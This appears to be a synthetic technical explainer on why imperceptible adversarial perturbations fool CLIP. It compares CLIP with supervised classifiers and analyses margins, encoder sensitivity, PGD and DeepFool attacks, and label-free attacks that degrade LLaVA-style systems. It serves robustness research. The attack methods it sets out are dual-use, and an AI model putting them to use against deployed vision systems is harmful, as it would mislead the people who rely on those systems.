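# Why tiny image perturbations move CLIP's embeddings so far

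## How does CLIP classify an image, and what does a small perturbation have to do to change the answer?

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a vector, called an embedding, and the other turns text into an embedding of the same size. Training brings the embedding of an image close to the embedding of its caption. Because images and texts share one space, CLIP can sort images into categories it wasn't trained on. It compares the image's embedding with the embedding of a short text for each category and returns the category whose text is closest. Many later systems, including the vision-language models LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, contain CLIP's image network.

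CLIP is also easy to fool. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too faint for a person to notice, computed to make a network give a wrong answer. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) reports that CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell from 59.69% to 1.46% under an attack that could shift each colour value by at most one grey level out of 255. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) allowed shifts of up to four grey levels and reports that average accuracy on 13 other datasets fell from 62.57% to 0.11%.

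Ordinary image classifiers, which learn a fixed list of classes from labelled examples, fail in the same way. We therefore need to explain both why CLIP is fragile at all and why it appears more fragile than ordinary classifiers, two questions that are easy to confuse. To answer them, we need to know exactly what a perturbation has to do, so we start with how CLIP chooses a label.

### Two encoders and one loss

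Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built the image encoder in two versions. One is a ResNet, a convolutional network; the other is a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence. The text encoder is a transformer too. A last linear layer maps each encoder's output into the shared space, and CLIP then divides every vector by its own length. All embeddings therefore have length 1 and lie on the surface of a sphere. (Below, "embedding" means this length-1 vector unless the text says otherwise.)

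For two vectors of length 1, the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at a right angle, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust CLIP* that multiplying the raw output for an image by any positive number changes none of its similarities, because only the direction counts.

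Training used 400 million image–text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. A batch of N pairs allows N² pairings of an image with a text, of which N are right. The contrastive loss raises the similarity of the right pairings relative to the wrong ones in the same batch. Write zᵢ for the embedding of image i, tᵢ for the embedding of its text and τ for a positive number called the temperature. Then

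L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(zᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·tⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(zᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ·tᵢ/τ) ) ]

The first logarithm contains the probability of picking the right text for image i out of all N texts. The second contains the probability of picking the right image for text i out of all N images. Averaging the two makes the loss symmetric.

The temperature τ sets how much a given difference in similarity counts. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07, let training adjust it, and capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100, so τ cannot fall below 0.01. Su and Balogh give 0.01 as the usual value. At that temperature, the loss requires little separation between the right text and the others. If an image's own text leads all 32,767 others by the same 0.104 in cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, it gets half the probability. A lead of 0.15 gives it 99%.

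### From captions to class labels

CLIP can use this matching ability for zero-shot classification, without further training. The user writes one prompt per class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding. CLIP then embeds the image and returns the class whose prompt embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. Radford and colleagues found that using the template "a photo of a …" instead of bare class names raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3%, and that averaging the embeddings of 80 templates added another 3.5%.

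Once the prompts are fixed, CLIP is an image encoder followed by a linear classifier whose weights are the prompt embeddings. This classifier differs only slightly from the last layer of an ordinary one: its inputs and weight vectors all have length 1, it has no bias term, and its weights come from a text encoder instead of from labelled examples. The same analysis of fragility can therefore cover both kinds of model, which makes it possible to compare them. The temperature doesn't affect the label, because dividing every similarity by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

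### How large is a small perturbation?

The perturbation budget, ε, is the most an attacker may change any pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 1/255 is one grey level. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after a given attack within a given budget, and it is hard to interpret without knowing both the attack and the budget.

A change of one grey level (1/255) is tiny for a single pixel, but it adds up across an image. CLIP commonly takes images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total. If every value changes by 1/255, the whole change has a Euclidean length of √150,528 / 255, or about 1.5. This is still under 1% of the length of a uniformly mid-grey image, which is 194 on the same scale. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural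 Networks and Input Dimension*, give the general rule that, for a fixed change per pixel, Euclidean length grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. Results for per-pixel and Euclidean budgets therefore need converting before they can be compared. A Euclidean budget of ε = 1/255 allows a change almost 400 times shorter than a per-pixel budget of 1/255 does.

### The standard attacks

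The allowed changes form a box around the image, and an attack searches inside that box. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. PGD starts from the image or from a random point in the box. It computes how the classification loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel value, then moves every value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. It returns any value that has left the box to the box's edge, then repeats the procedure. Su and Balogh, for instance, ran ten steps of 1/255 each and let no pixel value move more than 4/255 from the original.

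To test whether a search as crude as PGD can miss the worst perturbation, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The losses it reached clustered tightly, without outliers, which suggests that better solutions are hard to find by following gradients, at least on the small digit and object images they used.

However, PGD sometimes fails. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced its failures to its fixed step size and the usual loss. When a model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss shrinks towards zero, and rounding can make it exactly zero. On one published model, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel and PGD failed until Croce and Hein divided the model's outputs by a constant. This made the gradient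 usable without changing any of the predicted labels.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if none of them changes the model's answer. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's outputs. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 changes per image without using gradients. Across more than 50 published models, AutoAttack measured robust accuracy more than 10% lower than reported in 13 cases.

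CLIP's temperature τ doesn't affect which label it predicts, but it does affect the gradient that PGD follows. That gradient is a mixture over the wrong prompts, weighted by their softmax probabilities. At τ = 1, no prompt can have more than e² (about 7.4) times the weight of any other, while at τ = 0.01 almost all the weight can fall on the wrong prompt most similar to the image. Attacks reported as "PGD on CLIP" in two papers may therefore differ somewhat if they used different temperatures.

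A third attack needs neither labels nor prompts. It searches the same box for the perturbation δ that makes ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ as large as possible, where f is the image encoder, and the embedding can move in any direction. Schlarmann and colleagues proposed this objective for CLIP as the inner step of a training method that makes the encoder more robust. Xing and colleagues used it in a test-time defence, in which the user of the model perturbs a suspicious image again to push its embedding away from where an attacker has put it. The search has to begin from a random point because at δ = 0 the squared distance is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. This attack is the most informative of the three for explaining fragility, because it measures embedding displacement (how far the embedding moves) without involving the classes. However, both papers apply it to the raw encoder output, so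 some of the distance they obtain may be a change in length, which classification ignores.

### Distance to the boundary and sensitivity of the encoder

Take an image with embedding z, the prompt embedding t_y of its correct class and the prompt embedding t_j of some wrong class. The similarity margin is the lead of the right prompt over the wrong one:

m = z·t_y − z·t_j = z·(t_y − t_j)

It is positive as long as the right prompt is ahead. The label changes from y to j where m reaches zero, and the points where that happens form a flat boundary through the centre of the sphere, at right angles to the line from t_y to t_j. By ordinary geometry, the straight-line distance from z to this boundary is

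m / ‖t_y − t_j‖

The embedding must stay on the sphere, so its path is slightly longer, but at a distance of 0.1 the difference is about 0.1%. Dividing the margin by the distance between the prompts matters more, because a small margin between two nearly identical prompts can correspond to the same distance as a large margin between two very different ones. You therefore can't tell from the margin alone how close an image is to being misclassified. With many classes, the nearest boundary is the one that matters, and it may not belong to the prompt with the second-highest similarity.

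The attacker, of course, cannot push the embedding directly. He changes pixels, and the encoder turns the change into movement. For small changes the Jacobian J describes this conversion: it is a table with one entry for every combination of a pixel value and an embedding coordinate, and each entry gives the rate at which that coordinate moves when that pixel value changes. J here belongs to the whole encoder, including the final scaling to length 1. To first order, a perturbation δ moves the embedding by Jδ and so lowers the margin by

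δ · Jᵀ(t_j − t_y)

This is a sum with one term per pixel value. The attacker can make every term positive by raising the pixel values with a positive entry in Jᵀ(t_j − t_y) and lowering those with a negative one, each by the full ε. The margin then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute entries, written ‖·‖₁, and the label flips when

ε ‖Jᵀ(t_j − t_y)‖₁ > m

As a made-up example, if the margin is 0.05 and the budget is 1/255, a sum of 150,528 terms flips the label once the average absolute gradient entry exceeds 0.000085. No single pixel has to matter much. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues explain, its contributions largely cancel while the attacker's add up. If all entries are of equal size, the attacker's effect is larger by a factor of about √150,528, or 388.

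Dividing both sides by the distance between the prompts separates the two things that can go wrong:

ε ‖Jᵀu‖₁ > m / ‖t_y − t_j‖, where u = (t_j − t_y) / ‖t_j − t_y‖

The right side is the distance the embedding has to travel to reach the boundary, and the left side is how far the encoder can move it straight towards the boundary within the budget. An image can therefore be fragile because the boundary is near, because the encoder moves its embedding far, or both. The second property is called local sensitivity, the embedding displacement per unit of pixel change near a given image. Only movement in the direction u brings the embedding closer to a particular wrong label, so an embedding could in principle move a long way parallel to a boundary and keep its label.

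This way of splitting the problem predates CLIP. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved that the smallest label-changing perturbation is at least the margin divided by the steepest slope of that margin anywhere in the surrounding region. For a linear classifier the bound is exact and gives both formulas above, the distance m/‖t_y − t_j‖ for embeddings and the condition with the sum of absolute values for pixels. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) illustrates the result by plotting the margin against the size of the change. The curve must stay between two lines drawn from the starting point at the steepest slopes up and down, so it cannot reach zero before the lower line does. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) calls m a "class margin" and the smallest label-changing perturbation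 to the pixels an "input margin", and the network's sensitivity connects the two.

CLIP's encoder is not linear, so the first-order condition is only approximate. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that first-order terms dominated in the networks they tested, but those were ordinary classifiers. Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem avoids the approximation by using the steepest slope in a region, which is very hard to compute for a network as deep as CLIP. In practice, the smallest perturbation that changes the answer lies somewhere between a lower bound from theorems and an upper bound from attacks, and the gap between these bounds is wide.

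### Five proposed explanations

Each of the five explanations concerns one side of the inequality more than the other.

- Cosine-similarity geometry: scaling embeddings to length 1 and comparing only their angles turns modest changes in the encoder's raw output into large changes of direction, which would raise local sensitivity.
- Small margins between class prompts: prompts such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" have similar embeddings, so an image's lead is small and the boundary is supposedly near.
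- The modality gap: image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the sphere, which might leave every image almost equally far from all prompts and so shorten the distance to the boundary.
- High input dimension: an image has so many pixel values that tiny coordinated changes add up to a large movement of the embedding, which is a claim about local sensitivity.
- A contrastive loss that never penalises local instability: the loss compares images with texts but contains no term that keeps an image's embedding still when its pixels change slightly, so nothing in it holds local sensitivity down.

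The contrastive loss could also affect the distance, because it tends to spread embeddings evenly over the sphere, a property known as uniformity. An explanation can answer one of the two opening questions without answering the other. For example, an ordinary classifier with 224 × 224 inputs has as many pixel values as CLIP, so the pixel count might explain why both are fragile, but it cannot by itself explain a difference between them.

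### Which evidence should count for more

A theorem is certain only when its assumptions hold. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of inputs in networks with freshly initialised weights, but it took experiments to find out whether this survives training. A theorem alone establishes only a possible mechanism for the trained CLIP model, so theorems rank lowest here as evidence.

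A correlation at least concerns real models. It would be useful to know if CLIP variants with a larger modality gap also had lower robust accuracy, but those variants would probably differ in size and training data too. A controlled comparison removes most of this doubt by changing one thing, such as the training loss, while keeping the architecture, data and attack the same. It still does not separate the effect of the margins from that of the Jacobian, because a new loss can change both.

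The best evidence comes from changing one factor while holding the others fixed. Rewriting the prompts with the image encoder frozen comes close to this. Every image embedding and every entry of J stays the same, so any change in robust accuracy must come from the prompts. Interventions on the encoder rarely isolate one factor. For example, adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the encoder further on perturbed images, lowers sensitivity but also shifts the embeddings of unperturbed images, which changes their margins.

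Even an intervention that looks clean can change how often the attack succeeds without making the model more robust. Lowering CLIP's temperature raises the probability of the correct class on every image that CLIP gets right, but it doesn't move any decision boundary or make the embeddings more stable. PGD may still fail more often, for the reason Croce and Hein identified, which would make robust accuracy appear to improve.

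## Is CLIP more fragile than an ordinary image classifier?

CLIP appears to be more fragile than an ordinary (supervised) classifier on ImageNet. In the most direct comparison, the smallest perturbation that changes CLIP's label is four to ten times smaller than the smallest one that changes the label of a supervised classifier with the same architecture. It is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from CLIP's training method, because the models also differ in training images, accuracy and exposure to the test classes during training.

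### The RoZ benchmark

In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) paired four of OpenAI's CLIP models with supervised ImageNet classifiers: two ResNets and two Vision Transformers (ViTs). They attacked all of them on 1,000 random images from ImageNet's validation set. They call the benchmark RoZ ("Robustness on Zero-shot").

The most informative of their attacks is DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, whereas PGD looks for the most harmful perturbation within a size limit. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current image, which gives an exact formula for the shortest path to the boundary, and moves the image along that path (*DeepFool*, 2015). Because the real boundary is curved, one step may not change the label, so DeepFool repeats the step from the new point until the label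 changes. It then enlarges the total perturbation slightly to make sure that the image has crossed the boundary.

The table shows the median perturbation that DeepFool needed, measured as the largest change to any pixel value. The grey levels and ratios are calculated from the medians.

| Architecture | Supervised (pixels from 0 to 1) | CLIP (pixels from 0 to 1) | Supervised (grey levels) | CLIP (grey levels) | Ratio |
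|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.0020 | 0.0002 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 10 |
| ResNet101 | 0.0022 | 0.0003 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 7.3 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.0049 | 0.0008 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 6.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.004 | 0.0009 | 1.02 | 0.23 | 4.4 |

These ratios are approximate. A median printed as 0.0002 could be anything from 0.00015 to 0.00025, so the ratio for ResNet50 could be anywhere between about 8 and 14. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) also reports that DeepFool typically perturbs an image more than necessary, and that adding a line search at the end improves its results significantly. The medians are therefore upper limits on the perturbation needed for both kinds of model, but the ratios would change only if DeepFool overshot much further on one kind than on the other.

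The supervised models are fragile too. A perturbation of half a grey level is enough to change the supervised ResNet50's prediction on a typical image. Ordinary image files store only whole grey levels, so the attack has to alter the decimal numbers that the network receives.

### Why accuracy at 8/255 hides the difference

Wang and colleagues also measured robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 and found almost no difference. Under the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD, accuracy fell to 0.1% for the supervised ResNet50 and to 0% for CLIP's. This budget is about 16 times the supervised model's median perturbation and 157 times CLIP's, so any strong attack that can use the model's gradients defeats both nearly every time. A budget can separate two models only if it is large enough to break one but not the other. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) therefore recommends plotting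 the share of images still classified correctly against the budget. DeepFool's median estimates one point on that curve, the budget at which the share falls to one half.

BIM's medians give smaller ratios than DeepFool's. They are 0.002 for the supervised ResNets and 0.004 for the supervised ViTs, but exactly 0.001 for all six CLIP models that Wang and colleagues tested, two of which have no supervised partner. DeepFool's medians for the same six models range from 0.0002 to 0.0009, so the identical BIM medians probably result from how the attack's budget was chosen, not from CLIP. BIM needs a fixed budget, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), whose settings Wang and colleagues copied, uses a binary search to find the smallest one that works. If the search stops at a resolution of 0.001, it cannot return anything smaller, so BIM's ratios of 2 to 4 may understate the difference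 between CLIP and the supervised models.

A weaker attack, NES, shows the difference even at 8/255. It has no access to the model's gradients, so it estimates them by querying the model with randomly altered copies of the image. Under NES, accuracy fell to 57.9% for the supervised ResNet50 and 30.5% for CLIP's, and to 75.5% and 42.8% for the corresponding ViT-B/16 models. CLIP's lower starting accuracy explains only part of the gap, since the supervised ResNet50 kept 76% of its original accuracy and CLIP's kept 51%. The median perturbation NES needed was about nine times larger for the supervised model (0.027) than for CLIP's (0.003), close to the factor of ten for DeepFool.

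Only the transfer attacks gave mixed results. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on a supervised ResNet-152 and applied them to the models under test. With BIM, the supervised ResNet101 was 51.7% accurate and CLIP's ResNet101 was 56.7% accurate. But perturbations tend to carry over between similar models, and a supervised ResNet-152 presumably resembles the supervised ResNet101 more than it resembles CLIP. The result may therefore have little to do with how stable either model is.

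### What else differs between the models

The most obvious confounder is accuracy on unperturbed images, which was 76.1% for the supervised ResNet50 and 59.9% for CLIP's. This affects the medians because Wang and colleagues took them over all images. If an image the model already misclassifies counts as needing a perturbation of zero, about 40% of CLIP's images sit at zero, and its median falls only one-sixth of the way up the ranking of the images it gets right. The supervised model's median falls one-third of the way up. If distances increase evenly along this ranking, the supervised median would be twice CLIP's even if both models were equally stable on the images they get right. Correcting for this would reduce the original factor of ten to about five. For ViT-B/16, the same rough correction reduces 4.4 to a little under three.

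RoZ also measures fragility in a way that doesn't require the original label to be right. ImageNet-P consists of sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, for instance through noise, blur or a small rotation, and the score is based on how often the predicted label flips. CLIP's flip rate was about twice the supervised model's in all four pairs. These changes weren't chosen to fool the model, and many are much larger than one grey level. Uncertain predictions also flip more easily, and a less accurate model may well make more of them. Still, the result makes it less likely that CLIP's excess fragility is only an artefact of how the attacks count misclassified images.

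Familiarity with the classes may matter more. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, found that supervised models did better than CLIP on most of their collections of unusual and corrupted ImageNet pictures. They suspect this is because the supervised models had trained on the 1,000 classes in the test, while CLIP had to work from the class names.

Wang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, serve as a rough check. The supervised networks kept their ImageNet-trained encoders and learned the ten classes only through a new linear classifier on top. For the ResNets, the difference reversed and CLIP was less fragile, although Wang and colleagues describe the trends on the two datasets as similar. DeepFool's median was 0.0001 for the supervised ResNet50 and 0.0002 for CLIP's, and NES left them 1.1% and 17.7%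 accurate. CLIP's ViT-B/32 remained the more fragile of its pair, with a median of 0.0020 against 0.0106. (The ViT-B/16 pair is hard to interpret because BIM left the supervised model 91.1% accurate at a budget where DeepFool left it at 0%, so BIM must have failed.) Whether CLIP's encoder is more fragile thus depends partly on the task.

CLIP and the supervised models also differ in how many images they were trained on. CLIP was trained on 400 million image–text pairs, while ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.2 million photographs. The supervised ViTs may have seen many more. Wang and colleagues describe their supervised models as trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet, but their ViT-B/16 reaches 84.2% accuracy, close to the 85.5% of the one that Vishniakov and colleagues used, which was first trained on the much larger ImageNet-21K. If Wang and colleagues' ViTs were also trained on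 ImageNet-21K first, the ViT rows of the table compare CLIP with models that saw far more images than the supervised models in the ResNet rows.

The supervised ViTs in RoZ withstood about twice the perturbation that the supervised ResNets did, possibly because of extra pretraining. But *Battle of the Backbones* (2023) found ViTs more vulnerable than convolutional networks under PGD. It also found supervised networks less robust than self-supervised ones of the same architecture. Architecture evidently doesn't determine robustness consistently enough for us to compare training methods by matching architectures alone. Prompts seem to matter little here, since RoZ's variant of CLIP with automatically learned prompts was about as fragile as the original.

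CLIP nevertheless has a reputation for robustness, which comes from tests of natural variation, such as paintings and sketches of familiar objects. On ImageNet-R, a collection of such renditions, CLIP's ResNet50 was 60.5% accurate and the supervised one 35.1%. Radford and colleagues warned that such results do not necessarily mean that supervised learning on ImageNet causes the gap. The same caution applies to tiny perturbations, where CLIP does worse than the supervised model.

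### Two comparisons outside RoZ

*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) studies attacks on a different task, out-of-distribution detection, in which a model has to tell images of the expected kind from images of another kind. The expected images came from CIFAR-100 and the others from CIFAR-10. CLIP's score for an image was its highest similarity to any CIFAR-100 class name minus its highest similarity to any CIFAR-10 class name, which is closely related to the similarity margin.

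Fort measured detection by AUROC, the chance that the detector correctly ranks a random pair of images, one from CIFAR-10 and one from CIFAR-100. Guessing gives 50%. CLIP reached 94.68% on unperturbed images. Fort then perturbed 128 CIFAR-10 images so that the detector would mistake them for CIFAR-100 images, and at a perturbation size of 1/255, AUROC fell below 10%. This means that in more than 90% of pairs, the detector rated the perturbed CIFAR-10 image as more typical of CIFAR-100 than the real CIFAR-100 image.

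For comparison, Fort attacked a larger ViT fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. When the score was the network's highest class probability, AUROC fell from 94.28% to 27.48%. Both detectors started at almost the same AUROC, so initial performance cannot explain why CLIP fell further. But the models differ in size, training data and prior exposure to the classes, so this comparison isn't matched either. The scoring method also made a large difference. With a score based on distances between embeddings (the relative Mahalanobis distance), the same ViT still reached 71.84% after the attack.

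In one small test, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, found CLIP more resilient than XCiT-L12, a vision transformer trained to resist attacks. They report using FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, which normally takes a single PGD-style step as large as the whole budget. A model that withstands one step may still be fragile, because the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide once the image has moved the full distance. RoZ reports that on CIFAR-10, CLIP's largest ResNet was 62.8% accurate under FGSM at 8/255 but 0% accurate under BIM.

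Zhang and colleagues followed their attack for 80 steps, but this doesn't make the comparison much stronger. The probability of the target wrong class rose from 0.5% to 33% for CLIP and from 7% to 52% for XCiT-L12. Before the attack began, XCiT-L12 already gave that class 14 times as much probability as CLIP did. CLIP's probabilities also depend on its temperature, so they are hard to compare with another model's. By the last step, both models gave the wrong class a higher probability than the right one. Because Zhang and colleagues state no budget, this is very weak evidence to weigh against RoZ. XCiT-L12 was also trained to resist attacks, so it is not an ordinary classifier.

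### Newer encoders and stronger attacks

A matched test would train one architecture twice on the same images, once with class labels and once with captions, then attack both models equally hard and count only images that both classify correctly. No such test of a recent encoder seems to exist, and the 2026 comparisons each fall short in a different way.

*Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) includes SigLIP, a Google model that, like CLIP, learns from image–text pairs, but with a different loss. On the study's main measure, SigLIP stayed close to ordinary CLIP at every budget and far from four encoders trained to be robust. The study has no supervised classifier, and it cautions that SigLIP differs from CLIP in loss, scale and training recipe at once. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found the newer SigLIP 2 the most robust of several models at segmentation (marking out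 objects in an image), but it tested natural variation and misleading text in the picture, not tiny pixel changes.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, come closer to a fair comparison. They attacked 42 encoders, including CLIP, each with a linear classifier trained on the same 100 ImageNet classes, so CLIP no longer depended on prompts. They counted only images that the model had classified correctly before the attack, which removes the accuracy problem in RoZ's medians. But the encoders still differ in architecture and pretraining, and some had already learned ImageNet's classes.

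Their main finding, that a model can appear robust simply because the attack stopped too early, affects every comparison above. At the same budget, a ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct answers after 10 steps of PGD and 8.4% after 200. DINO ViT-S/16, a self-supervised network, lost only 2.0 percentage points between steps 10 and 200. Across all 42 encoders, the share of correct answers that survived 10 steps did not predict how much more a model would lose by step 200 (the rank correlation was −0.006). RoZ ran BIM for 12 steps at 8/255 and for 20 when searching for the smallest budget, and it allowed DeepFool up to 50 steps. If longer attacks would have hurt the supervised models more than CLIP, the true gap is smaller than RoZ reports.

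### Shared and excess fragility

Like CLIP, other networks are clearly fragile. A person easily recognises a photograph after a change of 8/255, but the supervised ResNet50 typically fails at a sixteenth of that. The cause of this shared fragility therefore cannot be specific to CLIP, its text encoder or contrastive training.

It is less certain that CLIP is more fragile than an ordinary classifier. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the difference is a further factor of ten, or perhaps five after allowing for accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 it disappears. Any explanation therefore has to account for why the difference depends on the task. The difference may be due as much to the supervised models' training on the tested classes as to any weakness in CLIP.

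## How far does a small perturbation move the embedding?

Random noise of a few grey levels rarely changes CLIP's answer, but an even smaller perturbation computed by an attacker usually does, and it often moves the embedding well past the class boundary. The encoder must therefore be very sensitive to certain pixel changes, so small margins between prompts cannot fully explain CLIP's fragility. The exact distances are less certain, because researchers have mostly published them as plotted curves and have scaled the embeddings differently.

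### Measuring displacement

For embeddings of length 1, the distance between the embeddings of a clean image and its perturbed copy is √(2 − 2c), where c is their cosine similarity. A similarity of 0.98 corresponds to a distance of 0.2, a similarity of 0.9 to about 0.45, and a similarity of 0.5 to 1. The image's similarity to any prompt can change by at most this distance.

Many measurements use the encoder's raw output instead, whose length can vary. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that the similarity to any text changes by at most twice the distance the output moves, divided by the output's length. They stated this bound for one image passed through two encoders, the original CLIP and a fine-tuned one, but it holds for any two vectors, so it also covers a clean and a perturbed image in the same encoder.

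Xing and colleagues measured the effect of random noise with a drift ratio:

drift ratio = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

Here f(x) is the raw output for image x, and n is noise that changes each pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε. The paper's symbol for the ratio is τ, which is unrelated to CLIP's temperature. A drift ratio of 0.2 means the output has moved by a fifth of its own length. It has turned by at most 11.5 degrees, so the cosine similarity is still at least 0.98. It may have turned less, because some of the movement may only have changed the vector's length.

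### Random noise and attacks

The table shows CLIP's accuracy (%) in Xing and colleagues' tests. The noise could change each pixel value by up to four grey levels, while the ten-step PGD attack could change it by only one.

| Dataset | Unperturbed | Random noise, 4/255 | PGD, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.69 | 59.34 | 1.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.12 | 81.18 | 0.74 |
| Caltech101 | 85.66 | 86.61 | 14.67 |
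| EuroSAT | 42.59 | 53.24 | 0.03 |
| Average of 16 datasets | 61.51 | 61.61 | 2.70 |

(The ImageNet figure of 1.46% in the introduction comes from the same study but from a different attack, Carlini–Wagner.)

The noise also has the larger Euclidean length. At 224 × 224 pixels, its length is typically 3.5, while that of a 1/255 perturbation is at most 1.5, so the attack succeeds because of its direction rather than its size. The noise lowers accuracy by four points on CIFAR-10 and raises it by eleven on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, but these changes nearly cancel in the average.

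The Jacobian J, which describes how the embedding responds to small pixel changes, shows how different the two cases can be. Write ‖J‖_F for the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To first order, uniform noise moves the embedding by a typical (root-mean-square) distance of

ε‖J‖_F / √3

An attacker can instead choose the combination of changes, each of size ε, that moves the embedding farthest. The embedding then moves by at least ε‖J‖_F, because that is the root-mean-square distance over all such combinations, and the maximum can't be smaller. It moves by at most √N times that distance, where N is the number of pixel values.

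For CLIP's 150,528 pixel values, the attacker can therefore move the embedding between 1.7 and 672 times as far as the noise does. The ratio is 672 if every pixel value moves the embedding along the same line and equally strongly, and 1.7 if the pixel values that affect the embedding all move it at right angles to one another. So we can infer very little about worst-case sensitivity to an attack from average sensitivity to random noise.

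### False stability

Xing and colleagues also used the drift ratio to compare clean images with images that PGD had already perturbed by up to 1/255, taking 100 images from each of 16 datasets. When they added noise of 1/255 or 4/255, the attacked images drifted unusually little. Under stronger noise, the attacked images' drift rose disproportionately, while the clean images' drift rose steadily. Xing and colleagues call this "false stability" because the images that drift little under small noise are the misclassified ones. Su and Balogh, who followed the same set-up, identify the encoder as CLIP's ViT-B/32.

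They plotted the drift ratios without listing them, but tests of their defence give a rough idea of the values. The defence adds noise of up to 4/255 to an image and computes the drift ratio. It perturbs the image again to push its embedding away only if the ratio is below a threshold. Accuracy on attacked images was 4.56% with a threshold of 0.05, 39.17% with 0.2 and 44.52% with 0.4. About 87% of the improvement between thresholds of 0.05 and 0.4 came from images with drift ratios below 0.2.

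On clean images, where the extra perturbation can only do harm, accuracy was 61.63%, 59.75% and 47.75% at the same thresholds. Only about 14% of the drop in accuracy came from images that drifted by less than 0.2. So most of the attacked images that the defence rescued drifted less than most of the clean images it damaged.

A small drift is still not a reliable sign of an attack, because clean images vary so much in how far they drift. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10, EuroSAT and PCAM, whose small images have to be enlarged for CLIP, the defence with a threshold of 0.2 gave exactly the same clean accuracy as noise alone. Presumably almost no clean image in these datasets drifted by less than 0.2. On ImageNet, however, the defence lowered clean accuracy from 59.34% to 49.39%, so many ordinary photographs must drift by less than 0.2.

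The cause of false stability is not clear. Xing and colleagues argue that an attack moves the image in the direction to which the encoder responds most strongly, and that random noise has only a tiny component in that direction. But random noise has only a tiny component in any single direction, whether the image is clean or attacked. By the formula above, attacked images can drift less only if the entries of the Jacobian are smaller overall at the attacked image, or if its raw output is longer, since the drift ratio divides by that length, and the argument does not show that either is the case.

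Attacked images are also unstable under other changes. Su and Balogh flipped and rotated images that PGD had perturbed by up to 4/255. An attacked image's embeddings all shifted in roughly the same direction, while a clean image's scattered. Small noise leaves most of the attacker's pattern in place, but a rotation moves it to different pixels, which may explain the difference.

Su and Balogh then used the shared direction to correct the embeddings, with a step seven times as long as the average shift. Average accuracy on 13 datasets rose from 0.11% to 80.94%, above the 62.57% that CLIP achieves on unperturbed images. Merely undoing the attack could hardly have raised accuracy above 62.57%, so the direction of the displacement must contain information about the right label, probably because PGD uses that label to compute the perturbation. Su and Balogh say their method exploits a flaw in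 untargeted gradient-based attacks, which push an image away from its right label without aiming for a particular wrong one.

### Attacks without labels

Label-free attacks avoid this problem because they use neither labels nor prompts. If they move the encoder's output far, the cause must be in the image encoder, and rewriting the prompts cannot change that.

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested such an attack on CLIP's ViT-L/14. It used 100 steps of PGD, with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, to minimize the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed features. The features changed more with the larger budget. They were the "image tokens" that systems such as LLaVA pass to a language model, one vector for each patch of the image, rather than the final embedding.

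At 4/255, the attack lowered those systems' average caption score on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, by 94.5%, and their accuracy on TextVQA, which asks questions about text in images, by 75.7%. Neither task involves choosing among class prompts, so small margins between prompts cannot explain these drops.

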